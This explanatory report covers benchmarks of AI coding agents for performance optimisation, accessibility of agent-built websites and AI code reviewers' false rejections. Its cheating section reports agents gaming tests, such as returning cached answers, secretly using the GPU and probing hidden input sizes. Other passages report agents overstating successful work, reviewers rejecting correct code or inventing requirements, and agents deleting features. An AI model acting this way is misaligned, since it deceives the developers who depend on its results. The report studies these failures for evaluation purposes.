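When a task has several timing tests, GSO combines the speedups with a harmonic mean, so that one large speedup can't hide a serious slowdown. If a change makes one test 1,000 times faster and another ten times slower, the geometric mean, a common choice for speedups, is 10, which looks like a large improvement. The harmonic mean is about 0.2, which reflects the slowdown that would make users of the slower part unhappy.

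When GSO launched in May 2025, the best model, Claude 4, solved under 5% of the tasks and GPT-4o solved none. By the end of that year, Claude Opus 4.5 was the first to reach 25%, according to GSO's winter update. Chen and colleagues recorded 41.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 in April 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI have released several stronger models since then, so the best agents today would probably score higher.

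The score depends partly on the machine, though. When Chen and colleagues replayed the 102 human solutions in GSO, only 39 met the benchmark's own standard in every replay. Rankings also depend on how a benchmark combines its results. Among eight models that appear on both leaderboards, GPT-5 came seventh on GSO and second on SWE-fficiency. SWE-fficiency uses a harmonic mean, so a model's ten worst tasks out of 498 carry between 58% and 83% of the weight in its score.

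### Whether agents find the slow code

Agents usually find something worth speeding up if they are told which workload to improve. Chen and colleagues pooled ten models' solutions to the 450 GSO and SWE-fficiency tasks that stayed valid in the replays. At least one model wrote a correct and faster version on 449 of the tasks, and at least one matched the human expert on 384. But these figures take the best result from ten models, and GSO gives agents a lot of help. Its prompt, reproduced on Epoch AI's *GSO* page, includes the script to optimise and instructions to time it before and after the change.

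Early agents often went wrong even with that help. Shetty and colleagues saw them misdiagnose the bottleneck, for instance by trying to parallelize work that Python lets only one thread do at a time. They also made superficial changes. When asked to speed up a function in NumPy, Python's main numerical library, OpenAI's o4-mini wrapped it in more Python and didn't change the slow C code underneath. Agents also struggled to implement the right changes. Even when the researchers gave o4-mini a description of the expert's plan, its success rate reached only 5.7%.

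Finding the slow part is harder in a system made of many separate services. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026) describes 65 tasks in which the researchers planted known causes of slowness in seven such systems. The best of nine agents scored 42 out of 100. Many of the failed changes were correct but made no measurable difference to the whole system's performance, as can happen when an agent speeds up a part that wasn't the bottleneck.

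It would make sense for agents that measure more to do better, but the evidence is mixed. *JETO-Bench* (2026) reports that an agent in the OpenHands harness solved 3% of the 81 tasks in PerfBench, a set of performance bugs from various projects built on Microsoft's .NET framework. According to Qi and colleagues, having the agent benchmark its own fixes raised this to 20%. Liu and colleagues examined 480 runs by five agents on the first version of Accelerate Bench and found a similar pattern:

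| What the agent did | Runs | Correct and at least 1.25 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| No timing or profiling | 61 | 11.5% |
| Timing only | 251 | 37.1% |
| Profiling | 168 | 44.6% |

Much of this gap comes from differences in the models and tasks in each row. After Liu and colleagues adjusted for those differences, timing was associated with a score 4.4 points higher than no measurement, with an uncertainty range from 4 points lower to 13 points higher.

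One agent optimised a matrix multiplication file, then compared the compiled programs and found them identical because the application called a different function. The agent then moved the optimisation to the function the application used.

The same experiments show how a reviewer could misjudge a good change. Liu and colleagues ran the same version of GROMACS, which simulates molecules, under four combinations of build and runtime settings. Its speed ranged from 0.29 to 2.12 times the original. In another program, delaying the loading of some large libraries barely helped on its own (1.01 times faster). Once a second change removed the program's need for those libraries, the delay made it more than six times faster. A reviewer who tested each change separately would have dismissed the delay as useless.

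### Speedups that come from cheating

A speedup can also be false because the agent has found a flaw in the test. The best-known case is the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that the Japanese company Sakana AI announced in February 2025. It wrote kernels (small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics chips), and Sakana reported that many ran 10 to 100 times as fast as standard code. Outside programmers tested the kernels and found that one, supposedly about 150 times faster, was slower than the original. The evaluation had left the correct answer in memory, and the kernel could pass the check by returning that answer without doing the calculation. Sakana acknowledged that its system had found a way to cheat, tightened the evaluation and said it would revise the paper. It later released a stricter benchmark, robust-kbench.

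GSO's developers later reported in *Hungry, hungry reward hackers, and how we catch them* (Shetty and Jain, 2025) that about 30% of models' attempts gamed the benchmark in some way. The correctness tests caught many of these, but 18% of all attempts were exploits that passed. Some stored the answers to repeated calls, some worked only for the test's inputs, and some deleted features. GSO's requirement to match 95% of the expert's speedup filters out most of these exploits, because crude tricks rarely run that fast, but Shetty and Jain put the share that still gets through at 1% to 5%.

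GSO now uses GPT-5 to look for the rest. The model receives the tests, the expert's change, the agent's change and a description of what counts as gaming the benchmark. GSO repeats the review in several separate runs and takes a vote on whether the agent cheated. This static review can catch faults that running the code missed. The cheating rates depend on GPT-5's judgement, and Shetty and Jain don't report the system's precision or recall, though they checked hundreds of the flagged cases by hand while tuning it.

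Budanaz and colleagues tried to design HPCAgent-Bench, a set of 722 small programs for agents to optimise, in a way that prevents cheating. An outside program does the timing, the final test uses new inputs that the agent can't see, and a speedup counts only if it is statistically significant. When the researchers deliberately reused the same inputs, one agent's program appeared to be 5,309 times faster because it had stored earlier answers, but it was 20 times faster on new inputs.

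Two of the agents' programs secretly used the GPU during a test meant for the CPU. Another agent tried to find the size of the hidden input, but the test reported only a speedup. It submitted code that paused for a time calculated from the input's size, so that it could work out the size from the reported speedup. This didn't help, because the final test used different inputs.

Automatic checks in HPCAgent-Bench flagged 54 of 10,633 submissions (0.5%) for a person to inspect. This rate isn't directly comparable with the cheating rate on GSO, which was 60 times higher, because it counts suspicious submissions, some of which may have been innocent. It also comes from three different models working under much tighter rules.

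It isn't always clear what counts as cheating. In one Accelerate Bench task, the equations have a special structure that allows a much faster direct solution, and Liu and colleagues accept this as a legitimate discovery. That solution would be useful for real data with the same structure, but would break a program whose data lacked it. Cui and Ma (2026) also found in *PERFOPT-Bench* that some of the largest gains came from shortcuts that only worked on the benchmark. They add hidden correctness tests and an audit of the steps the agent took.

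### Reviewing another agent's performance change

All of these benchmarks test agents that optimise code. Few studies give an agent somebody else's pull request and count the slowdowns it catches, as SecPRBench does for vulnerabilities, even though slowdowns can be common. Qi and colleagues cite research on two human-written projects, in which 19.6% of changes to one and 67.4% of changes to the other caused at least one significant regression.

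The closest evidence comes from an agent that Sehgal and colleagues used to prepare their measurements. The agent received the code and the diff, but not the author's description, and had to write a workload that exercised the changed code in both versions. A separate check required the workload to run at least 80% of the changed lines, or 50% for large changes.

The agent produced a usable workload for 91 of 150 pull requests, at about 37 cents each. Many of the failures were unavoidable, for example because the change only added features that the old version couldn't run. However, 16 of the workloads the agent reported as successful, about 15%, failed the check, so a team using such an agent would need its own check.

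Some of these workloads exposed regressions. A pull request by Google's agent Jules switched a photo program to ready-made thumbnails. The reviewing agent's workload put 500 unrelated files in the thumbnail folder, and the running time rose from 0.9 to 10.2 seconds. The system's records showed that the program listed the folder's contents about 42 times as often as before. Real users may not keep 500 unrelated files in that folder, and an agent-written workload may be unrealistic in other ways too.

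A pull request by Copilot for the same program shows why running time alone isn't enough to judge a change. It cut the running time by 12%, and Copilot attributed this to loading photos more efficiently. But the new version read more than twice as much data and used 32% more processor time, while spreading the work over 32 threads instead of 19. It could well be slower on a computer that is busy with other things.

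The study used fixed rules, not the agent's judgment, to classify changes as faster or slower. It therefore shows that an agent can often build what a performance review needs, but not that the agent would think to do so when given an ordinary pull request or would interpret the results correctly.

Existing reviews, whether by people or agents, let many ineffective changes through. Qi and colleagues re-ran 30 agent-written performance fixes that projects had merged. Eighteen worked as well as the agent claimed, three helped less, and nine brought no significant gain or made things worse. Fourteen of the 30 also changed the program's behaviour on inputs that the tests didn't cover. The best predictors of a merge were the agent's record in that project and how readily the project had merged other agent-written changes.

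Agents rarely include a test that would reveal a later regression. Qi and colleagues studied 1,262 agent-written performance fixes and found a performance test or benchmark in only 11%. Even when a test exists, it can be too light to show a difference in speed. *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs* (2026) examined 308 supposedly faster programs that showed no measurable advantage. In 209 of them, the improvement looked real, but the test inputs barely exercised the changed code. The researchers then had several agents write and repair more demanding tests, which substantially changed the conclusions about which code was efficient.

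A performance test's time limit matters as much as its input. Qi and colleagues describe one fix in which the agent Devin cut the running time of a function in the scheduling program Cal.com from about 6 seconds to 70 milliseconds. Devin added a test that fails if the function takes more than two seconds, and a maintainer suggested lowering the limit to one. Even with the lower limit, the test would still pass if a later change made the function 14 times slower.

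## Accessibility checks on websites built by coding agents

Software can find only some accessibility barriers, because others appear only when a person reads a page or tries to use it. In *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites*, Huq, Haider and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build 90 websites. Automated checkers found barriers on every one, including the 80 that passed every test of whether their features worked.

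### What a checker can settle

WCAG's four principles require that people can perceive a page's content, operate its controls and understand both, and that the page works with the software disabled people use. Each principle has success criteria, which are requirements that a page either meets or fails. The criteria have three levels, from A (the minimum) to AAA, and AA is the usual target.

A fixed rule can detect some accessibility faults, such as a missing form label. If the box for an email address has no label in the code, a screen reader announces a box but not what to type in it. A checker such as the widely used axe-core loads the page in a browser, looks for a label and reports a violation if there isn't one.

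Checking alternative text, the image description that a screen reader reads out, needs judgement. A rule can detect whether a photo of a bus timetable has alternative text, but not whether that text wrongly describes a sunset. A person or a model that can process images has to compare the text with the picture.

Other faults appear only when someone uses the page. For example, a menu might open when a keyboard user reaches it, and the Tab key might then cycle through its items without ever leaving. The user can't reach the rest of the page, which breaks the No Keyboard Trap criterion. Every item may look correct in the code, so a checker that examines the page as it first loads will probably miss the problem. Finding it requires someone to open the menu and try to leave it using the keyboard.

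Fathallah, Hernández and Staab (2025), in *AccessGuru*, call the missing label a syntactic violation, because a required piece of code is absent or malformed. The wrong description is a semantic violation, because the code is there but its meaning is wrong or empty. Their third category, layout, covers visual barriers such as text that is too faint.

Checkers are good at measuring faint text, because WCAG defines contrast as a ratio:

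(L1 + 0.05) ÷ (L2 + 0.05)

L1 and L2 are the luminance (roughly, the brightness) of the lighter and darker colours, from 0 for black to 1 for white. Ordinary text needs a ratio of at least 4.5 at level AA. On a white background, the grey #777777 has a ratio of 4.48 and fails, while #767676 has 4.54 and passes. Hardly anyone could tell the two greys apart, so a violation near the threshold may make no difference to a reader.

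Simple rules can catch a few of the crudest semantic violations. WebAIM (2025), an accessibility organisation at Utah State University, found that 13.4% of the images with alternative text on popular home pages had suspect text, such as the word "image", a file name or a repeat of the words beside the image. But simple rules miss most semantic violations. HTTP Archive, which crawls 17 million sites a month, cites a comparison of popular checkers in which each detected less than half of the accessibility errors.

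### Ninety websites

Huq and colleagues wrote requests for three websites: a course catalogue, a meal planner and a travel journal with charts. The requests described features and left accessibility to the agent, as a user who had never heard of WCAG would. All three sites were built by each of 22 combinations of harness (Codex, Claude Code or the open-source OpenCode), model and reasoning effort. Four of the combinations built each site three times.

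A separate agent then wrote a script for each site to carry out tasks a visitor would, such as creating a recipe and adding it to the week's plan. Three checkers examined the page at several points while the script ran. Checking at these points catches faults that a scan of the home page would miss, such as an unlabelled box in a form that opens only after a click.

The accessibility score combines two shares:

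100 × (1 − (P + C) ÷ 2)

P is the share of a site's elements that have a violation, and C is the share of the criteria covered by the checkers that the site breaks. If 14% of the elements have a violation and the site breaks 4 of 40 criteria, the score is 88, close to the agents' average of 88.3. That average is less impressive than it sounds, because a site with unreadable text in half its elements and no other fault would still score 74. The score also ignores severity, so a Save button with no name for screen readers counts the same as a low-contrast caption.

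Scores ranged from 73.9 to 97.2. The average site had 80 faulty elements, though one catalogue had two and one meal planner had 425. These were the most common violations:

| WCAG criterion | Typical fault | Sites (of 90) | Faulty elements per affected site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast (Minimum) | Text too faint | 90 | 62.7 |
| Name, Role, Value | Control with no name for a screen reader | 58 | 14.9 |
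| Info and Relationships | Structure visible on screen but missing from the code | 37 | 5.4 |
| Label in Name | Hidden name differs from the visible words | 36 | 8.7 |
| Language of Page | No language stated | 29 | 1.0 |
| Keyboard | Part of the page out of reach without a mouse | 22 | 1.3 |
| Non-text Content | Image or chart without a description | 21 | 7.0 |
| Target Size (Minimum) | Button too small or too close to another | 13 | 10.0 |

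Contrast violations are the most common partly because an agent picks a pale colour for secondary text, then uses it for dates, captions and table headings throughout the site. Changing that one value could fix dozens of elements. Language violations occurred on 29 of the 30 catalogues and on none of the other 60 sites, so the cause is probably specific to the catalogue project, such as the documents embedded in it, and not a general weakness of the models.

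Some faults affect people a developer may not think of, such as those who control the computer by voice. On one catalogue, a button displayed "EpochHistory, in context", but its hidden name was "Go to course catalog", so saying the visible words would not activate it.

On average, the agents spent 38 of their 79 actions per run checking their own work, but none of these checks, in any of the 90 runs, tested accessibility. Huq and colleagues could read the agents' reasoning in 81 runs, and it mentioned accessibility in 39 of them. As with the security flaws in SusVibes, thinking about the issue did little to keep the faults out of the code.

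The model made a statistically significant difference to the score. Over nine sites each, Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 92.9, DeepSeek V4 Pro 90.2, Qwen 3.8 Max 89.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol 84.8. The harness and the reasoning effort made no clear difference. When the same combination built the same site three times, its best and worst scores were 6.6 points apart on average, so DeepSeek's one-point lead over Qwen means little.

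### Where blind testers and checkers disagreed

Huq and colleagues also recruited three blind testers through a mailing list for blind and visually impaired professionals. Each carried out the same tasks on six sites, three of which the agents had built from the plain requests:

| Site | Problems reported by each tester | Faulty elements found by checkers | Criteria broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course catalogue | 4, 2, 3 | 6 | 4 |
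| Meal planner | 10, 7, 5 | 15 | 2 |
| Travel journal | 2, 2, 3 | 25 | 2 |

The checkers found the most faulty elements on the travel journal, but the testers had the least trouble there. They reported seven problems on the journal and 22 on the meal planner. Low contrast probably explains the difference, since faint text doesn't affect a blind person, but the study doesn't break down the 25 faulty elements by type. The planner also had a long form and a calendar, which required far more work from the testers, and a single unnamed control there can cause trouble repeatedly.

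The checkers may still be right about the journal, since a person with low vision might have struggled with it and nobody with low vision took part. But the results mean that a count of faulty elements is a bad way to predict which site a particular person will find hard to use. One tester isn't enough either, because the three reported between five and ten problems on the same planner. The counts also don't show how many of the testers' problems the checkers had found.

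### Compared with the rest of the web

A failure rate of 100% is hardly unusual on the web. Every February WebAIM runs its own checker, WAVE, on the home pages of the million most popular sites:

| Year | Home pages with a detected WCAG failure | Errors per page | Pages with low-contrast text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 95.9% | 56.8 | 81% |
| 2025 | 94.8% | 51.0 | 79.1% |
| 2026 | 95.9% | 56.1 | 83.9% |

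The rise in the first column is the first since 2020, and WebAIM's *Tolerating Inaccessibility* (2026) calls the result a significant setback. The headline of McSaveney's *Websites got less accessible in 2026 as AI sped up the build* (2026) links the rise to AI. According to *From Blind Edits to Verified Repair* (Wanscher, Lorensen and colleagues, 2026), WebAIM's 2026 report also names AI-assisted coding as a likely contributor.

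AI may well have contributed to the change in the failure rate, but the scan can't establish this because WAVE examines finished pages, which rarely show whether a person or an agent wrote them. The 2026 figures are also close to those for 2024, when coding agents were rare, so 2025 may have been a good year. *This, Still Not for Everyone* (Ott, 2026) suggests that a statistician would treat the change as normal variation. With a million pages, sampling error is far too small to explain a full percentage point, although changes in the list of popular sites might.

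Pages are also becoming more complex. Ott notes that the use of ARIA, a set of code attributes that describe parts of a page to screen readers and similar software, grew by 27% in a year. In 2025, WebAIM counted an average of 57 errors on pages that used ARIA and 27 on pages that didn't, but pages with ARIA also tend to be more elaborate, so the attributes may not be the cause. Contrast is probably the best hint of an AI effect, because it is the most common fault on agent-built sites and the only measure in the table that is clearly worse in 2026 than in 2024.

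The error counts from Huq and colleagues can't be compared with WebAIM's, because Huq and colleagues ran three checkers on whole sites, while WebAIM runs one checker on one page per site. None of this therefore shows that agents build less accessible sites than people do. Earlier studies that Huq and colleagues cite found that code from language models was slightly more accessible than code by people, though its accessibility was still poor.

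### Giving the agent accessibility instructions

A skill is a file of instructions, sometimes with scripts attached, that an agent loads when a task matches the skill's description. Huq and colleagues found 3,658 distinct skills on GitHub whose main purpose is web accessibility, and tested two of the 50 most widely copied. One describes a general accessibility audit, and the other covers only contrast and includes three scripts that measure it. The team edited both so that an agent, after building a site, would apply them without being asked, then had agents rebuild 24 of the sites with each skill.

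| | No skill | General skill | Contrast skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accessibility score | 88.1 | 92.1 | 92.6 |
| Elements with low contrast | 12.5% | 4.6% | 4.0% |
| Runs with at least one accessibility check | 0 of 24 | 11 of 24 | 19 of 24 |
| Feature tests passed | 97.4% | 78.4% | 94.3% |

Both skills raised scores by more than chance would explain, but every site built with them still had violations. The agents used 53% more tokens with the general skill and 41% more with the contrast skill.

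Fewer than half the agents given the general skill ran any accessibility check, even though the skill is a guide to running them. More agents ran checks with the contrast skill, and 157 of the 166 checks in those runs used the supplied scripts. Agents seem more likely to use a ready-made tool than to follow advice. For a team that can add only one skill, the contrast skill looks like the better choice, since it matched the general skill on accessibility and agents using it broke far fewer features.

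The general skill raised the scores of all eight travel journals and seven of the eight meal planners, but only four of the eight catalogues. In several runs, the agents introduced new barriers by giving buttons longer hidden names that no longer contained the visible words, the same mistake as on the EpochHistory button. The broken features are an example of a wider problem, in which reviewers damage working code. Meal planners fared worst, passing 62.5% of their feature tests with the general skill and 93.1% without it.

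The blind testers' reports showed a smaller improvement than the scores did. Across the three pairs of sites, they reported 38 problems without the general skill and 32 with it. In the nine comparisons of a tester's two counts, the count fell in five, stayed the same in three and rose in one. Since each tester did the same tasks on both versions, practice might explain some of the drop.

One possible reason for the gap is that agents with the general skill often ran axe-core, which was also one of the three checkers used to calculate the score. An agent that fixes the problems axe-core reports will do better on axe-core, even if the page is no easier to use.

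### Repair, and scanning again with the same checker

The same problem affects studies in which a model repairs faulty pages. In *LLM Based Web Accessibility Repair*, Oyelayo, Abushaqra and colleagues (2026) gave 308 pages to Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, and used axe-core to count the violations before and after repair.

The average number of violations per page fell from 3.98 to 1.68, and about 80% of the pages improved, but only 25.7% ended with no violations. Nearly a third of the repairs also changed the page's structure by more than the team allowed, which might affect how the page looks or works.

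Letting the model try again didn't help. In a second version of the experiment, the model got feedback and up to three attempts. It passed the team's validation on the first attempt for 67% of pages and on the second for 2%, and failed all three attempts on the other 31%. The final average was 1.71 violations, and the cost was 52% higher.

Fathallah and colleagues, by contrast, found that one retry helped a good deal. Their system, AccessGuru, repairs one violation at a time. If its checker still finds a fault, the model tries once more, and the system keeps whichever version scores best, including the original. With GPT-4, the retry raised the severity-weighted reduction in violations from 72% to 84%. The most likely explanation for the different outcomes is that AccessGuru's model received feedback on one small piece of code, whereas Kimi received feedback on the page in general. Oyelayo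 and colleagues suggest that pointing to the exact faulty element might have worked better.

AccessGuru fully repaired 204 of 250 syntactic and layout violations, or 82%. This rate is for single violations, so it isn't directly comparable with the 25.7%, which is for whole pages. A model that repaired each violation at that rate, independently of the others, would clear about 44% of pages with four violations. It may also add new violations when it edits the whole page. On one Ars Technica page, Kimi's repair raised the number of violations from 17 to 24. Some of its new code hid controls from screen readers but left them reachable by keyboard, so a blind user could land on a button that the screen reader doesn't announce.

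Each study used one checker both to find these violations and to test whether the repair had worked, which can make a repair look better than it is. Oyelayo and colleagues put axe-core's coverage at 30% to 50% of the WCAG criteria, so a page that passes may still break many criteria it doesn't test. A repair can also satisfy a rule without helping anyone. Adding the alternative text "image" to a photo removes a violation for missing text but tells a screen reader user nothing about the photo. Deleting the photo also removes the violation. Fathallah and colleagues found that, with simpler prompts, the model sometimes dropped troublesome elements and returned nine of the 16 it had received.

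Suppose a page has ten barriers and the checker can detect four of them. A model repairs three properly, gives the fourth a meaningless label and creates a new barrier of a kind the checker doesn't cover. The checker's count falls from four to zero, but a disabled visitor would still face eight barriers.

A checker's verdict on a whole page can mean little, as a detection test by Oyelayo and colleagues shows. They tested whether axe-core and Kimi could identify which of 662 pages had accessibility violations. Half the pages were originals with violations and half were corrected versions. Axe-core's F1 was 0.66 and Kimi's was 0.65, while a program that flagged every page would have scored 0.67. By the study's figures, axe-core flagged about 90% of the pages labelled as corrected, so either many of the corrections were incomplete or axe-core was wrong about them.

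AccessGuru uses GPT-4o instead of rules to detect semantic violations, giving it the code and a screenshot of the page. On 16 real pages, GPT-4o reported 104 semantic violations, while the rule-based checker found 97 violations of other kinds. The team doesn't give precision or recall, but says the model sometimes reported violations that didn't exist.

Two annotators with web development and accessibility experience judged that GPT-4 had fixed 53 of 55 semantic problems, for example by replacing the alternative text "image" with a description of a woman reading a vitamin box in a pharmacy. The sample is small, but their judgment is better evidence than a second scan because they read the new text. Repairs to link text resembled human repairs the least. The model couldn't open the file behind a link called "Click here", so it couldn't supply the right text, "Download quarterly report".

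### Testing whether edits do harm

Wanscher and colleagues tested their repair agent on ten websites with obvious accessibility violations and ten with a strong reputation for accessibility, including gov.uk and Wikipedia. They included the second group because testing only on faulty pages can easily miss the damage an agent might do to good ones. An ideal agent would change very little on a site that is already accessible.

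The agent is a browser extension that changes pages for one user and leaves the original site alone. A small model on the user's own computer reads the page's CSS, the code that controls its appearance, and adds rules meant to improve features such as text size, contrast and spacing. One researcher compared screenshots from before and after, using a list of 18 requirements. Of the six models, one never produced usable code. The other five each tried all 20 sites:

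| Sites | Trials | Improved | Made worse | No net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With obvious violations | 50 | 10 | 6 | 34 |
| Already accessible | 50 | 14 | 14 | 22 |

Across all the sites, the agent made pages better 24 times and worse 20 times. It looks mildly useful when only the faulty sites are counted. The worst edit added four violations to an accessible site, and no edit removed more than two. The models mostly improved text size and line spacing, which one CSS rule can set for a whole page. They did badly on contrast because they were given only the CSS, not the page itself, and had to guess which text colour would appear on which background.

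The models tested were small and all from 2025 or earlier, while current agents can take screenshots and inspect the page. The success rates are therefore out of date, but the control group of good pages would be just as useful for testing a stronger model.

Wanscher and colleagues then built a system that checks each edit before keeping it. The system counts the violations on a page, applies the model's CSS and counts again. It keeps the edit only if the total has fallen and no new type of violation has appeared. Otherwise it restores the page and prompts the model again, up to three times.

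The researchers tested the system on 42 pages of their own, 30 with planted faults and 12 without. It found all 57 planted faults and raised no false alarms. For the harm test, they replaced the model with a simple program that always proposed damaging CSS, and the system rejected all 126 proposals, three for each page. When a different program supplied the correct repairs, the system accepted them on all 30 faulty pages. Neither the harm test nor the repair test used a language model, so the results show that the filter works as designed but not how often a real model would produce a useful edit that the filter accepts.

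The planted faults were also of the types that the system's checks cover, and its guarantee covers only harm that those checks can detect. An edit that made a paragraph of faint text invisible would remove a contrast violation and might add no violation that the checks recognise, so the system could accept it. Wanscher and colleagues therefore still want a person to look at a sample of the accepted edits.

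## How often AI reviewers reject correct code

Current AI reviewers reject about 4% of short, correct programs when they give only a verdict, and about 6% when they must also explain the problem and fix it. These estimates come from *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026), which repeated an experiment in which older models had rejected 42% and 61%, respectively. Newer models probably account for much of the difference, but some programs the benchmarks labelled correct also turned out to have bugs.

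### The original experiment

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, review short Python programs one at a time without running them. The study used 737 pairs of programs, each with a correct and a buggy program for the same written requirement. The pairs came from HumanEval and MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), both sets of small exercises, and from QuixBugs, a set of algorithms with known bugs.

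The shortest of the three prompts asked only for a yes-or-no verdict on whether the code met the requirement. Another also asked for an explanation. The most detailed asked for a verdict and, if it was no, an explanation and corrected code.

AI reviewers rejected correct code more often when they had to justify their decisions. The average false rejection rate rose from 41.9% with the shortest prompt to 60.7% with the fullest, while the false acceptance rate fell only from 11.5% to 7.9%. GPT-4o changed the most, with its false rejection rate on MBPP rising from 35.9% to 87.9%.

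Jin and Chen call this overcorrection. They sorted the models' reasons for 4,190 wrong rejections. In 48.2% of cases, the model claimed an error in the program's logic, often without giving an input that would show it. In another 14.1%, it added a requirement that the task didn't contain. Complaints about style or speed were rare. GPT-4o's verdict contradicted its explanation 61 times, and in 93% of those cases the model rejected a program that it described as fine.

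### The same programs with newer models

Farrag gave the same programs and prompts to six models from six companies, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, and added Java versions of the HumanEval programs. These are the average false rejection rates:

| Models and labels | Verdict only | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Five older models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Six newer models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
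| Six newer models, audited labels | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Six newer models, adjudicated labels | 3.7% | 5.9% |

The top two rows use the same Python programs and the same scoring, so corrected labels can't explain the drop from 60.7% to 20.3%. Better models are the most likely reason, although the sampling settings and system prompts also changed.

The fullest prompt still made all six models stricter. On the original labels, it multiplied the false rejection rate by 1.37, close to the 1.45 in the first experiment. Because the rate started lower this time, it rose by only 5.4 percentage points, compared with 18.8 before.

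Most of the six models were small and cheap, and larger models may do better. With the fullest prompt and the audited labels, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8% of the correct programs and Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 18.6%.

### "Correct" programs with bugs

The biggest fault Farrag found was in the tests that came with the MBPP programs. Each test defines a function called "check" that contains three assertions, which stop the program with an error if a result is wrong. However, the test never calls that function, so the assertions never run and any program that loads will pass.

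All 533 supposedly correct MBPP programs passed these tests, and so did 252 of the buggy ones. When Farrag added the missing calls, 507 of the correct programs still passed and none of the buggy ones did.

Repeated programs increased the effect of the labelling errors. The 533 pairs cover only 91 different exercises, so the same correct program appears about six times on average. Eight faulty programs were labelled correct, and together they appear 46 times. A reviewer that noticed the bug in one of them was marked as making a false rejection for every copy.

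Some programs also appear to have been wrongly counted as buggy. More than half of the distinct buggy MBPP programs didn't compile, mostly because of wrong indentation, which the prompts told reviewers to ignore. With the indentation restored, 28 of them were apparently correct, so a reviewer that followed its instructions and accepted one of these would have been marked wrong.

To produce the audited labels, Farrag ran the programs against the strongest public tests available and excluded those whose labels didn't match the results. Farrag then compared disputed programs with their written requirements and found that 79 of the 424 programs still labelled correct had defects. One program was supposed to return the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. Given 7, it returned 6, but 6 factorial is 720, which isn't divisible by 7.

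In many of these cases, the reviewers had been right. One round of checks exposed 39 of the defective programs, and a reviewer had already correctly identified the defect in 29 of them.

The adjudicated rates of 3.7% and 5.9% include these corrections. They may be slightly too low, because Farrag looked for defects mainly in programs that reviewers had rejected, and defective programs that every reviewer accepted still count as correct. The rates also depend on what counts as a bug. Twenty-nine programs fail only at a numeric limit, and counting those as correct raises the rates to 5.0% and 8.7%.

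Wrong labels can also make reviewers look too lenient. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested reviewers on 120 pairs of hardware designs written in Verilog. In six pairs, the design labelled buggy was equivalent to the correct one and failed its test only because of how the simulator worked. Mahmud removed these six pairs, which had accounted for half of the bugs that reviewers appeared to miss.

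### Giving the reason before the verdict

On the remaining 114 pairs, Mahmud also found that models tended to be too strict. Together, twelve models made 325 false rejections and missed 59 bugs. Their false rejection rates ranged from 1.8% for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 58.8% for the much older GPT-4.1. All but one model missed at most 3.5% of the bugs.

Accuracy depended heavily on whether the model gave its verdict or its reason first. The standard prompt asked for the verdict first. When Mahmud asked for the reason first and told the model to trace the logic step by step, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 70% to 86%, mostly because it rejected correct code less often. On the three models that clearly benefited, putting the reason first raised accuracy by an average of 8 points even without the instruction to trace the logic. Adding that instruction but keeping the verdict first lowered accuracy by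 one point.

A language model writes its answer in order, so an explanation that follows the verdict cannot change it. In one case, Gemma 4 gave the verdict "correct" and then explained that the design was buggy.

Jin and Chen asked for the verdict first in all three of their prompts, and Farrag kept that order. Their results are therefore poor evidence against letting a reviewer reason before it decides. The order may matter less for newer models, because many of them reason before answering, and Mahmud found that such models changed little.

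### What the extra false alarms buy

The fullest prompt has some advantages for a developer. It caught about as many bugs as the shortest one, with a false acceptance rate of 0.8% against 1.0%, and it also produced a proposed fix. When Farrag's reviewers correctly rejected a buggy program, their fix passed the task's tests 93.1% of the time, or 85.1% on the two strongest sets of tests.

The explanations were good too. Language models judged that 99.5% of them identified the planted bug. Jin and Chen reported only 38% to 75%, but they measured whether the explanation named the right category of bug, which a developer hardly needs to know. In one of Farrag's examples, Claude Haiku showed that a greatest common divisor function, given 35 and 21, kept calling itself with the same two numbers, and it corrected the faulty line.

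A fix for code that already works is riskier. Of 121 fixes that reviewers proposed for programs still classed as correct after adjudication, 35 (29%) failed the tests or didn't run. A bad fix does little harm if a developer tests it before using it, but unchecked fixes broke working programs when Claude and Codex reviewed each other's code.

Agents that can edit code may change it even when it is correct. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), three agents received five correct pull requests with instructions to review and fix them, 25 runs per agent. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unnecessary edits in 16 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in all 25. Claude Fable 5.1 made them in 20 runs and deleted the new feature in the other five. When the agents also had an outside checker, it reported nothing to fix, and they left the code unchanged in all 75 runs. Five pull requests is a very small sample, and an instruction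 to fix code suggests that it has a fault.

### Showing the reviewer what the code does

Farrag also tested whether showing the reviewer results from running the code would reduce false rejections. The requirements often include a few examples, and for each one the reviewer saw what the program returned, what it should have returned and whether the two matched. This lowered the false rejection rate by 1.5 points on the audited labels and by 0.4 points on the adjudicated labels, though the smaller drop could be chance.

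The small effect makes sense because many of the disputes were about inputs the examples didn't cover, such as very large or negative numbers, so passing the examples couldn't settle them.

Farrag then let an agent, OpenAI's Codex using GPT-6.2 Astra, run code while reviewing 300 HumanEval programs. It accepted none of the buggy programs but rejected 26 of the 143 labelled correct (18.2% on the audited labels). In 168 of the 171 reviews where it used commands, it wrote its own version of the program and ran only that, which can't show that the submitted program fails. Mozilla's agents, by contrast, had to trigger a suspected fault in Firefox itself before reporting it.

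A filter designed by Jin and Chen runs both the original code and the proposed fix. It overturns a rejection if the two behave identically, or if the original passes the tests and the fix fails. In their experiment, it cut the false rejection rate on HumanEval from 54.8% to 16.3%. In the replication, it overturned 62 of 195 rejections of Python programs labelled correct. Many of the other rejections were probably justified. In 64 cases, the original and the fix gave different results on an input that the requirement allows, and in 57 of those the requirement supported the fix.

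### When faults are rare

A false rejection rate of 4% or 6% sounds low, but it can still produce mostly false alarms. If p is the share of submissions that are buggy, r is the reviewer's recall and f is its false rejection rate, then

precision = p·r ÷ (p·r + (1 − p)·f)

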